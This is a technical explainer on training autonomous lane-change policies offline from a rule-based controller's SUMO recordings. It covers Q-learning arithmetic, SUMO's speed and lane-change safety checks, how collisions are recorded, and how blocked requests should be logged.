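# Safety of driving policies learned off-policy from a rule-based controller with a safety module

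## How a driving policy is learned from a rule-based driver's data

A driving policy is a function that takes a description of the traffic around a car and returns a manoeuvre. Engineers can write one by hand as a set of rules, or obtain one by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy to maximise a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, which is dangerous on a road, so some developers record a hand-written policy driving in a simulator and train a new policy on the recordings. The hand-written policy is called the logging controller, though "behaviour policy" is more common in the technical literature. It often runs alongside a safety module, which is software that checks each manoeuvre or speed and blocks or changes any it classifies as unsafe.

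The recordings contain only manoeuvres that the logging controller selected and the safety module allowed. A policy that repeated them would not improve on the controller, so the learned policy has to depart from them. It then relies on estimates for manoeuvres that rarely or never appear in the data, some of which end in collisions.

In one well-documented case, researchers at the University of Freiburg and BMW published a series of lane-changing studies in 2019 and 2020 using SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning method called DeepSet-Q and the setup that the later papers reuse.

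### One lane change in numbers

Suppose a car on a three-lane motorway has a desired speed of 24 metres per second (about 86 km/h) but is stuck at 18 behind a slower car, and the left lane is free. The state is all the information the policy receives at this moment, which consists of the car's own speed, whether there is a lane to either side, and the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The possible actions are to keep the lane, change left or change right. Each action is followed by a reward, a number that scores the step. In the Freiburg studies, the reward is 1 at the desired speed and falls in proportion to the deviation from it, minus 0.01 for a lane change. Staying behind the slow car gives a reward of 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. Moving left gives 0.74, because the car has not yet had time to speed up.

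A policy that maximized only the next step's reward would therefore never overtake. Reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, but multiplies each by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, for example, driving at the desired speed forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the free lane lets the car reach that speed, 24 m/s, by the next step and hold it, changing left now is worth 0.74 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.74.

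That total is a Q-value, the estimated total future reward of taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. Acting well afterwards includes changing lanes at the next step if the gap stays open, so a car that keeps its lane now need not stay at 18 m/s. The Q-value of keeping the lane is therefore 0.75 + 0.9 × 9.74, or about 9.52. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value and moves left. The margin is only 0.22, so an estimation error of that size would reverse the choice.

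Q-learning is a way of estimating these totals from recorded transitions, each of which consists of a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. For every transition it nudges the old estimate towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the current estimate for changing left is 8, α is 0.1, and a recorded lane change brought a reward of 0.74 and led to a state whose best action has an estimate of 10. The bracket comes to 9.74, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9.74, about 8.17. Over many passes through the data, the estimates for earlier decisions come to include the benefit of the open road they lead to.

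The maximum makes a poor driver's data useful because the update uses the action with the highest current estimate in the next state, whatever the logging controller did there. However, the recordings may not include that action in that state, in which case nothing in the data supports its estimate.

Real traffic has too many states for a table of Q-values, so Huegle and colleagues train a neural network to estimate them. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the bracketed term above. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the values inside the maximum, which keeps the target from shifting with every step. The researchers also train two pairs of networks and use the lower of the two predictions, because a maximum over noisy estimates tends to be too high.

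### Off-policy learning, offline learning and imitation

Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data produced by another. Offline learning is the stricter case in which the dataset is fixed and no new driving takes place during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that many off-policy algorithms keep collecting data as they learn, so the term "off-policy" does not specify whether the policy tries out its own choices during training. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction.

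In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) wrote a simple rule-based controller for overtaking two slow vehicles and added its trips to the training data of an off-policy learner. The learner also keeps driving in the simulator, so if it overrates a dangerous manoeuvre, it will sooner or later try it, have an accident, and receive a reward of −10, which corrects the estimate. An offline learner gets no such correction before deployment.

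The Freiburg papers train their policies offline, though they mostly describe the method as off-policy. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues state in *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) that they train on a fixed store of transitions. In preliminary experiments for DeepSet-Q, the group tried proximal policy optimisation, an on-policy method that needs fresh data from the current policy at every round, but gave it up partly because it required so much training.

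Imitation learning is a different method that can use the same recordings. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict the recorded action from the state, without using the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this assumes an expert produced the data, whereas offline reinforcement learning can make use of mediocre driving. Behaviour cloning is therefore unsuitable for the Freiburg data, because the logging controller changed lanes at random and a perfect imitator would do the same.

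Imitation can fail even when the demonstrations are good. Levine and colleagues give a known bound for a cloned policy that errs with probability ε on the states in its training data. Over a trip of H decisions, the number of mistakes can grow with H²ε, because one mistake takes the car into situations the expert never visited, where more mistakes follow. If an expert could also label the states the policy reaches, the number of mistakes would grow with Hε. With a 1% error rate and 100 decisions, the policy would make about one mistake with those labels, but without them it could err throughout the trip.

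*From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) compares imitation learning with offline reinforcement learning on the same Waymo recordings of human drivers and finds that offline reinforcement learning gives a considerably more robust policy than the best imitator. It used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value estimates of actions with little support in the data. DeepSet-Q has no such safeguard, so the result is only weak evidence for plain Q-learning on a fixed dataset.

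### Why developers use a rule-based driver

Researchers use data from rule-based drivers mostly because it takes little effort to collect. In *PADriver*, Kou, Jia and colleagues (2025) built a highway-driving dataset from 25 hours of simulated driving by nearly 20 people and 235 hours of rule-based or random driving in the same simulator. They used the data for imitation, but it would be just as easy to collect for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a heuristic controller takes much less effort to design than an optimal one and still gives a learner something useful to start from.

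Learning from a driver's data takes a lot of it because lane changes are rare. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Surrogate Q-Learning for Autonomous Driving*, estimate that collecting 500,000 transitions takes roughly 280 hours on the road. They compare a simulated driver that changes lanes as often as possible, in 20% of its actions, with a more realistic one that does so in 5%. In those 280 hours, the first would record about 100,000 lane changes and the second about 25,000. No test driver could keep up the first rate in real traffic. Training a policy by letting it drive is no easier at this scale. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, call it infeasible for their task because the car would have to execute too many actions.

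The third attraction is that the trips should be free of crashes. With a safety module switched on, the logging controller can drive quite wildly and still produce long, uninterrupted recordings. This makes data collection convenient, but the policy can't learn the consequences of a crash from these recordings, even if many more are collected in the same way.

Rule-based drivers have remained a source of training data since the Freiburg studies. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) lists the rule-based driver PDM-Lite as one of two popular sources of demonstrations for imitation in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. In the closest recent work, *SEG-Parking*, Yang, Peng and Ma (2025) had a classical path planner and a tracking controller park the car, and trained a policy offline on the resulting data. They replaced the controller's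 action with a random one at a small fraction of steps so that the data would show some alternatives to what the planner would have done. *LEAD* (2025) observes, however, that policies trained to imitate experts in simulators still struggle once they drive for themselves, even though simulators can supply virtually unlimited driving data.

### The Freiburg and BMW setup

The DeepSet-Q study uses a three-lane ring road 1,000 metres long. During data recording it carries 30 to 60 vehicles, or one per 50 metres of lane at the upper end. The other vehicles are passenger cars of four driver types, which have top speeds scattered around 12, 18, 21 and 24 m/s and differ in how willingly they make room for others. The learning car has a desired speed of 24 m/s, so it nearly always has another car to overtake.

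Every two seconds the policy chooses to keep its lane, change left or change right, but it does not control speed. A separate low-level controller, which training does not change, accelerates the car towards the desired speed. A safety module maintains the distance to the car ahead and checks whether each lane change is safe. If a change fails this check, the car stays in its lane.

The state covers all vehicles within 80 metres ahead and behind. For each one, the network receives the relative distance, relative speed and relative lane. The number of vehicles varies, but an ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs, and solving this problem was the subject of the paper. Huegle and colleagues used an architecture called Deep Sets, in which one small network processes each vehicle separately, the program adds up the results, and a second network turns the sum into a summary of the scene.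 The sum can include any number of vehicles, and their order does not affect it. A final network takes this summary, the car's own speed and the availability of neighbouring lanes, and outputs three Q-values, one for each action.

The main dataset holds 500,000 transitions. The logging controller that produced them drove with SUMO's safety module enabled and made a random change to the left or right "whenever possible", regardless of whether the change gained anything. This makes its data better for learning than a sensible driver's in one respect, because it includes both useful and useless changes in similar traffic, which Q-learning can tell apart by their rewards. Data from a driver who overtakes only when it helps would not show what happens when overtaking doesn't help.

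The reward for a step is

r = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired − p

where v is the car's speed and p is 0.01 if the action is a lane change and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose the value 0.01 by experiment. It is a light penalty: at a desired speed of 24 m/s, it equals the loss from driving 0.24 m/s too slowly for a single step.

The reward formula has no term for collisions, so a crash would lower the reward only by slowing the car down. Newer studies usually include a collision penalty. Yang and colleagues subtract a fixed amount for any collision, and the −10 in the overtaking study serves the same purpose. Adding a penalty to the Freiburg reward would have changed little by itself, because the data contain no collisions and the penalty would never enter an update. Safety therefore depends entirely on the module, both during recording and when the learned policy drives. Training teaches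 the policy to get ahead, and without the module, nothing it learned would keep it out of a lane that another car occupies.

### The result against SUMO's own driver

The group tested DeepSet-Q at 13 traffic densities, from 30 to 90 vehicles on the ring, with 20 random scenarios for each, and repeated the training ten times. They compared it with a car that never changes lane, a car steered by LC2013 (SUMO's standard rule-based lane-change model), and learned policies with other network designs. DeepSet-Q performed best and had the lowest variance. Its score fell from 215.5 with 30 vehicles to 126.7 with 90. A convolutional network, the type common in image recognition, scored 203.2 and 123.9 on the same scenarios. The differences shrink in dense traffic because every driver has little room to manoeuvre. The paper also reports initial tests with five lanes and with noisy sensors.

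The paper shows the margin over LC2013 only as a gap between curves and gives no number. The comparison also favours DeepSet-Q, because the score follows the reward on which it trained, and LC2013 does not optimise that reward. Still, the comparison shows that Q-learning learned a policy from the records of a driver that changed lanes at random, and that this policy makes better progress than a standard hand-written one. The result concerns speed and comfort. Because the safety module filtered every lane change, the score could hardly show whether the policy itself had learned anything about danger.

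The second 2019 paper used the same approach with a different network, Graph-Q, which links each car to its neighbours in a graph so that it can represent how vehicles affect one another. Huegle and colleagues report that Graph-Q outperforms DeepSet-Q except in very light traffic. They also built a harder road, with extra fast lanes on two 250-metre stretches, and trained a related method on another 500,000 transitions collected in the same way. The learned policy spent 39% of its driving time in the fast lanes, which SUMO's rule-based cars rarely used.

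### Where the blind spots come from

A dataset's coverage is the set of state-action pairs it contains and how often each occurs. A blind spot is a situation or action that matters for safety but is missing from the data or very rare. Blind spots in Freiburg-type data have three sources.

One source of gaps in the data is the logging controller's habits. In the group's 2020 study, a DeepSet-Q policy trained on the trips of a driver that never changes lane learned to stay in its lane, and drove much more slowly than one that could also learn from the surrounding cars. That failure was harmless and easy to spot. A controller that changes lanes often but never moves in behind a braking lorry, for example, leaves a similar gap that is much harder to notice.

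The safety module also creates gaps in the data. When it blocks a lane change, the car stays in its lane, and the data don't show what the change would have led to. These gaps fall on exactly the manoeuvres that the module classifies as dangerous, so the Q-values for those manoeuvres are extrapolated from safer ones.

The third source is the simulated traffic. Every other car on the ring changes lanes according to LC2013, is 4.5 metres long and has the same limits on acceleration and braking. Logging more hours of driving will not add drivers who behave in ways that SUMO's models cannot produce, and testing the learned policy in the same simulator will not expose it to such drivers either.

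## What the simulator's safety module blocks and allows

The safety module in the Freiburg papers is a set of checks inside SUMO that limit a car's speed and lane changes. A researcher's program controls a simulated car through TraCI (Traffic Control Interface), and SUMO tests each request against limits that its driver models compute. The program can also use TraCI to switch off most of the checks, so two datasets recorded "with SUMO's safety module" may have had different checks switched on.

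### The safe following speed

The checks build on a rule that Stefan Krauß and colleagues developed in the 1990s for what became SUMO's default car-following model. A car's speed is safe if the car could still stop behind the car ahead when that car brakes to a standstill. Suppose the follower drives at speed v, keeps that speed for a headway time τ, and then brakes with deceleration b. It covers vτ before braking and v²/2b while braking. The leader, at speed V and with deceleration B, covers V²/2B, and there is a gap g between the two cars. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, give the condition as

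v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2B) + g

If both cars brake equally hard, multiplying by 2b turns this into v² + 2bτv ≤ V² + 2bg. The highest speed that satisfies it is

v_safe = −bτ + √(b²τ² + V² + 2bg)

In the Freiburg setup, the braking deceleration b is 4.5 m/s² and the reaction time τ is 0.5 s. With a leader at 15 m/s and a gap of 10 m, the safe speed is −2.25 + √(5.06 + 225 + 90), or about 15.6 m/s. At that speed the follower covers 7.8 m before it brakes and 27.2 m while braking. The total of 35 m equals the leader's braking distance of 25 m plus the gap.

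The gap in the formula is the distance between the bumpers minus a minimum gap that the cars should keep even at a standstill, as a SUMO developer explains in the mailing-list thread *krauss model*. Huegle and colleagues set this minimum to 2 m, so the bumpers in the example are 12 m apart.

At every step, SUMO takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the speed the car can reach by accelerating, and the car's maximum speed. A car travelling at 15 m/s with a target speed of 24 m/s could reach 16.3 m/s in half a second at the Freiburg acceleration of 2.6 m/s², but the safe speed limits it to about 15.6 m/s. The model can then subtract a random amount from the result to imitate imperfect driving.

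SUMO's default model no longer uses the square-root formula. Erdmann and Wagner explain that the formula assumes smooth motion, whereas SUMO moves cars in discrete steps, and that this mismatch could cause collisions. The current code, in *MSCFModel.cpp*, adds up the braking distance step by step. With half-second steps, a leader at 15 m/s stops in 21.4 m instead of 25 m. The follower's braking distance also shrinks, and the safe speed is 15.7 m/s. The formula is therefore accurate enough for hand calculations, but a program for predicting SUMO's overrides should use the discrete version.

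Krauß proved that cars obeying a simplified form of this rule never collide under certain conditions. According to Erdmann and Wagner, the simulation step must not exceed τ, the follower must not brake harder than the leader, and the cars must start in a safe state. The second condition is needed because a follower with stronger brakes may start braking too late. In Erdmann and Wagner's example, the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s². The follower would stop behind the leader's final position, but it hits the leader before either car has stopped. SUMO avoids this by assuming that the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower. Every car on the Freiburg ring brakes at 4.5 m/s², so the problem does not arise there.

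### Speed requests

A program can also set a car's speed directly, and the speed mode determines which checks SUMO applies to the request. The mode is the sum of the values of the checks that are turned on. SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* page lists these values: 1 for the safe speed, 2 for the acceleration limit, 4 for the deceleration limit, 8 for right of way at junctions and 16 for red lights. The default, 31, turns on all five, so if a program sets the speed to 24 m/s in the example above, the car drives at 15.7 m/s at most.

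Mode 0 turns off all five checks. The car would jump to 24 m/s and close the 10 m gap to its leader in about 1.1 seconds. Two other checks stay on in mode 0 because their switches turn them off rather than on. Switch 32 disables right of way inside junctions, and switch 64 disables the speed limit. Mode 96 sets both switches, so it turns off every check. On a ring road without junctions or traffic lights, modes 0 and 96 differ only in the speed limit.

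Even mode 31 cannot always keep a car at a safe speed. Jakob Erdmann, a SUMO developer, explained on the project's mailing list in 2018 that the deceleration limit takes priority over the safe speed, which takes priority over the acceleration limit. If another car cuts in and the safe speed suddenly falls from 24 to 15.7 m/s, braking at 4.5 m/s² slows the car only to 21.75 m/s in the next half-second. The car is then still above the safe speed, and whether it hits the other car depends on what the other car does next.

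The Freiburg policy chooses only lanes. If SUMO's own car-following model controlled the car's speed, the first three switches had no effect, because they apply only to speeds that an outside program sets. In that case, the lane-change checks matter much more.

### Lane-change requests

A car may change lanes if there is physical space for it and it will not be too close to its new leader or follower. SUMO calculates each required distance as if one car were already following the other in the target lane. It subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's, which includes the headway time.

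With the Freiburg parameters, if a car at 18 m/s pulls out ahead of one at 24 m/s, the rear car needs 70.1 m to stop and the front car needs 31.5 m, so SUMO requires a gap of 38.6 m. If the rear car is going only 15 m/s, it can stop in 28.9 m, which is less than the front car needs, so SUMO requires no safety gap. A policy can therefore learn to cut in very closely ahead of slower cars, because the module classifies this as safe.

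The required gap also depends on settings that readers of the results may not see. SUMO's default headway of 1 s, twice the Freiburg value, would raise the required gap from 38.6 m to 50.6 m. The code also relaxes the rule if the rear car is already braking, so the same lane change needs only 26.6 m when that car is braking fully.

SUMO sometimes blocks a lane change because of a car that is missing from the policy's input. A developer explains in the 2018 thread *Cooperative lane-changing* that the check extends back as far as the longest braking distance of any possible follower. The Freiburg state covers 80 m. The fastest drivers there have top speeds of up to 29 m/s, and a car going 12 m/s needs a gap of about 88 m to move out in front of one at that speed. If the faster car were 85 m behind, SUMO would block the change even though the policy's input shows an empty lane. The data could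 then contain two identical states with different outcomes for the same request.

The lane-change mode controls both these checks and SUMO's own lane-change model, which changes lanes to stay on the route, let others in, gain speed, or keep right. The mode sets whether SUMO may change lanes for each of these reasons. It separately sets how strictly SUMO checks requests from outside. The table shows what the four common settings do.

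| Mode | SUMO's own lane changes | Request into a gap that is too short | Request with another car alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1621 (default) | Allowed unless they conflict with a request | Blocked while the gap is too short | Blocked |
| 512 | Off | Blocked while the gap is too short | Blocked |
| 256 | Off | Carried out | Blocked |
| 0 | Off | Carried out | Carried out, so the cars collide |

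In SUMO's source code, the lane-change model first marks a change as blocked if a gap is too short. When a change is requested from outside, mode 0 always deletes that mark, and mode 256 deletes it unless the cars would overlap. Modes 512 and 1621 leave it in place.

The "collision avoidance" in mode 256 covers only the moment of the lane change, so the cars can still collide afterward. Suppose a car at 18 m/s moves in 5 m ahead of a car at 24 m/s. The rear car closes 3 m during its half-second headway and another 4 m while braking at 4.5 m/s² to match speeds, so the 5 m gap is too short even if the front car never brakes. Mode 512 would have blocked the change because it requires nearly eight times that gap.

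Modes 512 and 1621 apply the same gap check, but in mode 1621, the default, SUMO may change lane on its own when the policy chooses to keep its lane and the program therefore sends no request. The dataset would then record the result of a lane change as the result of "keep lane". The program can prevent this by explicitly requesting the current lane, which cancels conflicting changes, or by using mode 512.

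Each lane-change request has a duration, and a blocked request stays active until it expires. With a duration of 2 s and half-second steps, SUMO may block a change at first and carry it out a second later. Huegle and colleagues do not report the lane-change mode or the request duration, so anyone reproducing their data has to guess both.

### Traffic that makes room

While a lane-change request is waiting, SUMO may change how nearby cars drive. *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO* (Erdmann, 2014) describes how a car that cannot change lane adjusts its own speed and influences the cars in its way. In response, a follower in the target lane may brake or stop accelerating, and a leader may avoid speeding up. A follower may also change lane to clear a space. Erdmann justifies this by noting that real drivers react to turn signals.

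By default, SUMO marks outside requests to change lanes as urgent in modes 1621 and 512, which activates the speed adjustments. Mode 512 turns off the learning car's spontaneous lane changes, but other cars still make room for it.

How much they help depends on the parameter lcCooperative. In the 2022 mailing-list thread started by Hriday Sanghvi, *Different behavior when setting Lane change mode vs. setting lcParameters*, Erdmann explains that a car with the value 0 never adjusts its speed, while a car with the value 1 fully adopts the speed the model calculates for it. The Freiburg drivers with top speeds around 24, 21, 18 and 12 m/s have values of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, respectively. The fastest drivers are the most dangerous to pull out in front of, and they give no help.

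Another rule limits the effect on overtaking. In the 2014 model, when a follower was too fast for a car to cut in front of it, the follower would slow down for a change to the left only if the changing car was driving faster than 27 m/s. The Freiburg car has a desired speed of 24 m/s. If this threshold still applied in 2019, followers helped the car mostly when it changed to the right, or when a single round of braking was enough to open the gap.

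Sanghvi's own test suggests that the settings can greatly affect traffic. He ran 100 vehicles in mode 512 along a 1,000-metre road with two free lanes. The run took 241 steps with the default lane-change parameters and 172 with three of them, including lcCooperative, set to 0. Erdmann attributed the difference to speed adjustments. Because Sanghvi changed all three parameters together, the test does not isolate the effect of cooperation. It also does not show how often a driver made room for a particular car.

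A request to change lanes can make another driver brake and open the gap the car needs, which is a danger for a learned policy. Q-learning records the request to move left, the gap and the car's increase in speed, but not the other driver's braking, and the Freiburg reward has no term for that braking. The learned policy may then request lane changes when traffic is too tight, relying on gaps that real drivers would not provide. The opposite effect is also possible, because the learning car may lose reward by slowing down to fit into a gap.

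SUMO also coordinates lane changes between cars. According to its *Safety* page, all cars choose their speeds simultaneously, but the program handles lane changes one at a time, starting with the car furthest ahead, so each check takes earlier moves into account. This largely prevents two cars from moving into the same middle lane from opposite sides, so the data contain few examples of this familiar motorway danger.

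Developers can make the traffic less helpful by setting lcCooperative to 0 for every vehicle, which stops the speed adjustments. Alternatively, they can combine the switches for modes 256 and 512 to get mode 768, which keeps the full gap check but carries out a request only if the gap already exists. The learning car will then complete fewer lane changes per hour, but those will show more accurately which gaps it can use without help.

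### When the protection fails

SUMO's documentation lists several ways to cause rear-end collisions even with the checks on. Two of them are setting the headway τ shorter than the simulation step and setting it shorter than the vehicle's action step. The action step is the interval at which a car recalculates its speed and lane. Between recalculations, SUMO moves the car with the last calculated acceleration, so the car cannot react to anything new.

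The Freiburg numbers are ambiguous on this point. Huegle and colleagues used a headway of 0.5 s and a simulation step of 0.5 s, which just satisfies the first condition. They also report that the "action step length for the reinforcement learning agent" is 2 s. This could refer to SUMO's setting of that name or to how often the policy makes a decision.

If the researchers changed SUMO's setting, the learning car had a headway of a quarter of its reaction time. In the earlier example, the car travels at 15.6 m/s behind a leader at 15 m/s. If the leader brakes hard just after the car has decided to hold its speed, the car covers 31 m before it can respond and another 27 m while braking, about 58 m in all. It has only 37 m available, the leader's 25 m stopping distance plus the 12 m between the bumpers, so the two collide. A headway of 2 s in the formula would have limited the car to 10.9 m/s.

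If the 2 s was only the decision interval, SUMO still checked the car's speed every 0.5 s and the guarantee held, though with no margin. This seems more likely, because a lane change in the Freiburg setup also takes 2 s, so deciding every 2 s lets each one finish before the next begins. A log of the car's acceleration at every simulation step would settle the question, because the acceleration would change only at every fourth step if SUMO checked the speed only every 2 s.

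Other failures come from deliberate settings. SUMO can add errors to drivers' perception of distance and speed, make them misjudge how hard the car ahead can brake, or insert vehicles at unsafe distances. Researchers use these options to study accidents because, as Erdmann and Wagner note, a crash-free model is an obstacle to modelling traffic safety. A program can also bypass the checks by accident. TraCI's moveTo command is convenient for setting up a scene, but it places a car at a chosen position without testing for collisions, so the scene may start in a state the safety rule does not cover.

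### What a collision looks like in the data

By default, SUMO registers a collision when the gap between two cars falls below the minimum gap, even if they do not touch. The default minimum is 2.5 m, and the Freiburg studies used 2 m. The developers chose this threshold to detect errors in the car-following model, which should never let the gap get so small. With the option collision.mingap-factor set to 0, SUMO counts only physical contact as a collision.

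After a collision, SUMO by default "teleports" the rear car to the next section of road on its route, where it drives on undamaged. The recording continues, and a learner receives the collision as an ordinary transition from one state to another.

This can make a collision look like successful overtaking. In the earlier lane-change example, the car was stuck at 18 m/s behind a slow vehicle, and changing left had a Q-value of 9.74. Suppose the car instead keeps its lane, gets too close and ends up on an empty stretch of road, where it reaches 24 m/s by the next step. The transition has a reward of 0.75 and leads to a state worth 10, so the update target for keeping the lane is 0.75 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.75, which makes driving into the slow vehicle score slightly higher than overtaking it.

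A jump in absolute position would reveal the teleport. At 24 m/s a car covers 12 m in half a second and 48 m between two decisions, so a much longer jump is suspicious, except where the ring's coordinates restart at zero. But the Freiburg state contains only relative positions, so a teleport would appear only as a sudden replacement of all the surrounding traffic, which someone with only the stored transitions could easily miss.

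After a collision, SUMO can remove both cars, issue a warning or leave them where they are. It can first hold them in place for a set time, so that traffic backs up behind them. It can also write every collision to a separate file. If the developer sets this up before recording, they can use the file to end the recorded trip at the collision and assign a penalty. Without the file, an absence of crashes in the dataset is weak evidence that none occurred.

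### Safeguards in Flow and CARLA

Flow, a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, for training driving policies in SUMO, adds its own failsafes. One limits a car to a speed from which it could stop in time even if the car ahead stopped instantly. The formula therefore leaves out the braking distance of the car ahead, and the 10 m gap in the example allows 7.5 m/s instead of 15.6 m/s. This protects the car better, but the data will contain even fewer examples of close following, so the learned policy has to extrapolate further to handle it.

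CARLA's built-in autopilot, the Traffic Manager, checks whether the car's planned path conflicts with nearby vehicles and brakes if it does. It does not filter commands from another controller, so it does not protect a policy that operates the steering and pedals itself. Users can make the autopilot ignore other vehicles part of the time to produce dangerous situations. CARLA simulates the physics of collisions and has a sensor that reports them, so the data can include crashes labeled as such.

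## Recording what was requested and what was executed

When a safety module blocks a lane change, the car executes a different action from the one the logging controller requested. A step at which the two actions differ is called an override. A standard training record holds only one action per step, so whoever writes the recording program must choose which one to store. This choice determines what a policy can learn about the manoeuvres the module blocks.

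Suppose the controller requests a left lane change while another car is alongside. The safety module blocks the change, so the car stays in its lane. The table shows four ways to record this step.

| Recording convention | Entry in the log | What a learner can infer about changing left |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | Left | It has the same result as keeping the lane, apart from any penalty |
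| Executed action | Keep lane | Nothing |
| Both actions and an override flag | Left, keep lane, blocked | The module blocks it in this state |
| No blocked requests, because the controller requests only changes that are possible | Keep lane | Nothing |

None of these entries shows what would have happened if the car had moved left.

Researchers have not agreed on whether to train on the requested action or the executed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys methods that guarantee safety during training, including 17 general-purpose methods that replace or correct unsafe actions. Five of these train on the requested action, six on the requested action with a penalty for the override, and two on the executed action. The other four fit none of these groups.

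### A margin of 0.01

The Freiburg reward includes a penalty of 0.01 "for choosing a lane change action", in the words of Huegle and colleagues. Suppose the log contains requested actions and the penalty applies to the request. After a blocked request, the car drives on as if the controller had chosen to keep the lane, so it has the same speed v and reaches the same next state s′. The two Q-values are

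Q(s, keep) = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, left) = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired − 0.01 + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

All the terms except the penalty are identical, which leaves

Q(s, left) = Q(s, keep) − 0.01

The car stuck at 18 m/s in the earlier example receives a reward of 0.75 per step. If it stays stuck permanently and γ is 0.9, keeping the lane is worth 7.5 and requesting the blocked change to the left is worth 7.49. The policy's only learned reason not to cut in front of another car is this difference of 0.01, which is the same whether the other car is alongside or the gap is one metre too short. If the log instead contained a collision that ended the trip with a reward of −10, changing left would be worth −10.

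A neural network may not preserve such a small difference. An error of 0.13% in one of the two estimates is enough to reverse their order. The policy would then request the change, but the safety module would hide this mistake in a test.

Even a policy with perfect estimates may request dangerous changes, because its input does not always show whether the module will block them. A successful change is worth 9.74, as in the earlier example, and a blocked one that leaves the car stuck permanently is worth 7.49, a difference of 2.25. The request is then worth making if its chance of success exceeds 0.01 / 2.25, or 1 in 225. Training on such a log therefore favors requesting a change at almost every gap and relying on the module to block the dangerous ones.

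The derivation also assumes that a blocked request does not affect traffic. In SUMO, a waiting request can make other drivers brake and open a gap. The blocked request becomes better than keeping the lane if this raises the value of the next state by more than 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011, which is the value gained by driving 0.27 m/s faster for a single step.

A larger penalty on all lane changes would widen the margin, but it would also discourage useful overtaking. With a penalty of 0.5, the car would no longer change lanes to gain 1 m/s, because driving 1 m/s faster from the next step onward is worth only 0.9 × 10 × 1/24, or about 0.38. Penalizing only overrides would avoid this, but the log must then record which requests the module blocked.

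The same problem occurs outside driving. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call it action aliasing, meaning that several unsafe requests lead to the same executed action, and therefore to the same reward and next state. They study safety filters that replace an unsafe continuous action, such as a motor's thrust, with the nearest safe one. Accurate Q-values are then identical for all requests that the filter maps to the same safe action, so the policy cannot learn from them which way to change its request to make it safer. In their quadrotor example, the requested action stayed outside the safe range throughout 50 policy updates, and the filter did not correct it to the best safe action.

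### Logs of executed actions

If the log contains executed actions, the blocked change appears as "keep lane" with a reward of 0.75. This accurately records keeping the lane, but leaves no data for Q(left) in that state. The network then estimates Q(left) from other states, including those in which the left lane was free and the change was worth 9.74. Training on a log of requests would at least lower the estimate to 7.49. The executed-action log therefore does less to make the policy cautious, even though both logs describe the same trips.

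The reward has to match the stored action. If the program stores "keep lane" but subtracts the penalty because the controller requested a change, it lowers the value of keeping the lane. The error is minor with a penalty of 0.01, but a penalty of 1 for overrides would teach the policy to avoid staying in its lane when changing lanes is dangerous.

A controller that requests only possible lane changes leaves the same gap in the data. The check takes place before the request, so the log contains no overrides, which could give the impression that the module was never needed. If the controller also changes lanes whenever it can, it stays in its lane only when both sides are blocked, so the data lack examples of staying in lane in open traffic, too.

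### What the Freiburg papers leave open

The Freiburg papers do not describe how the researchers recorded blocked requests. Each stored transition contains only one action and has no field for an override.

The wording leaves unclear whether the recorded actions are those requested or those executed. A penalty for "choosing" a lane change suggests requested actions, as does Huegle and colleagues' statement that the car keeps its lane if the chosen change is unsafe. However, the logging controller made random changes "whenever possible", which could mean that it requested only changes the safety module would allow.

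Another hint comes from *Deep Surrogate Q-Learning*, in which the driver that changes lanes as often as possible does so in only 20% of its actions. A driver that always tried to change lanes would request a change every time, and one choosing at random among the three actions would do so two times out of three. The 20% therefore seems to measure executed changes rather than requested ones. This is weak evidence about the 2019 data, which the researchers may have recorded differently. If those data contain executed actions, the policy did not have even the 0.01 margin.

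*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit et al.) replaces the lane-change penalty in the reward with a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds. Without the penalty, a blocked change would have exactly the same Q-value as keeping the lane if the log stored requested actions. The method does not need these values to differ, because a separate planner determines which changes are safe and the policy chooses only among those. The planner can check any stored state, so training needs no override flag. But it predicts traffic with its own model, which can disagree with SUMO's check. If the planner allows a change that SUMO blocked during recording, the Q-values will not rank that change below keeping the lane.

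### Penalising overrides

A log with the requested action, the executed action and a flag is the most useful, because a developer can derive the requested-action and executed-action logs from it. The developer can also use it to apply a penalty c only to overrides, which widens the margin in a blocked state from 0.01 to 0.01 + c without affecting successful lane changes.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the recording conventions on a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. Training on requested actions with an override penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. On average, it also outperformed learning with no safety module. Training on executed actions helped when the module chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it substituted a random safe one. They suggest this is because the policy is less likely to have chosen a random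 substitute itself, which particularly harms on-policy methods. They recommend training with the penalty where possible, and training on executed actions only for off-policy learning.

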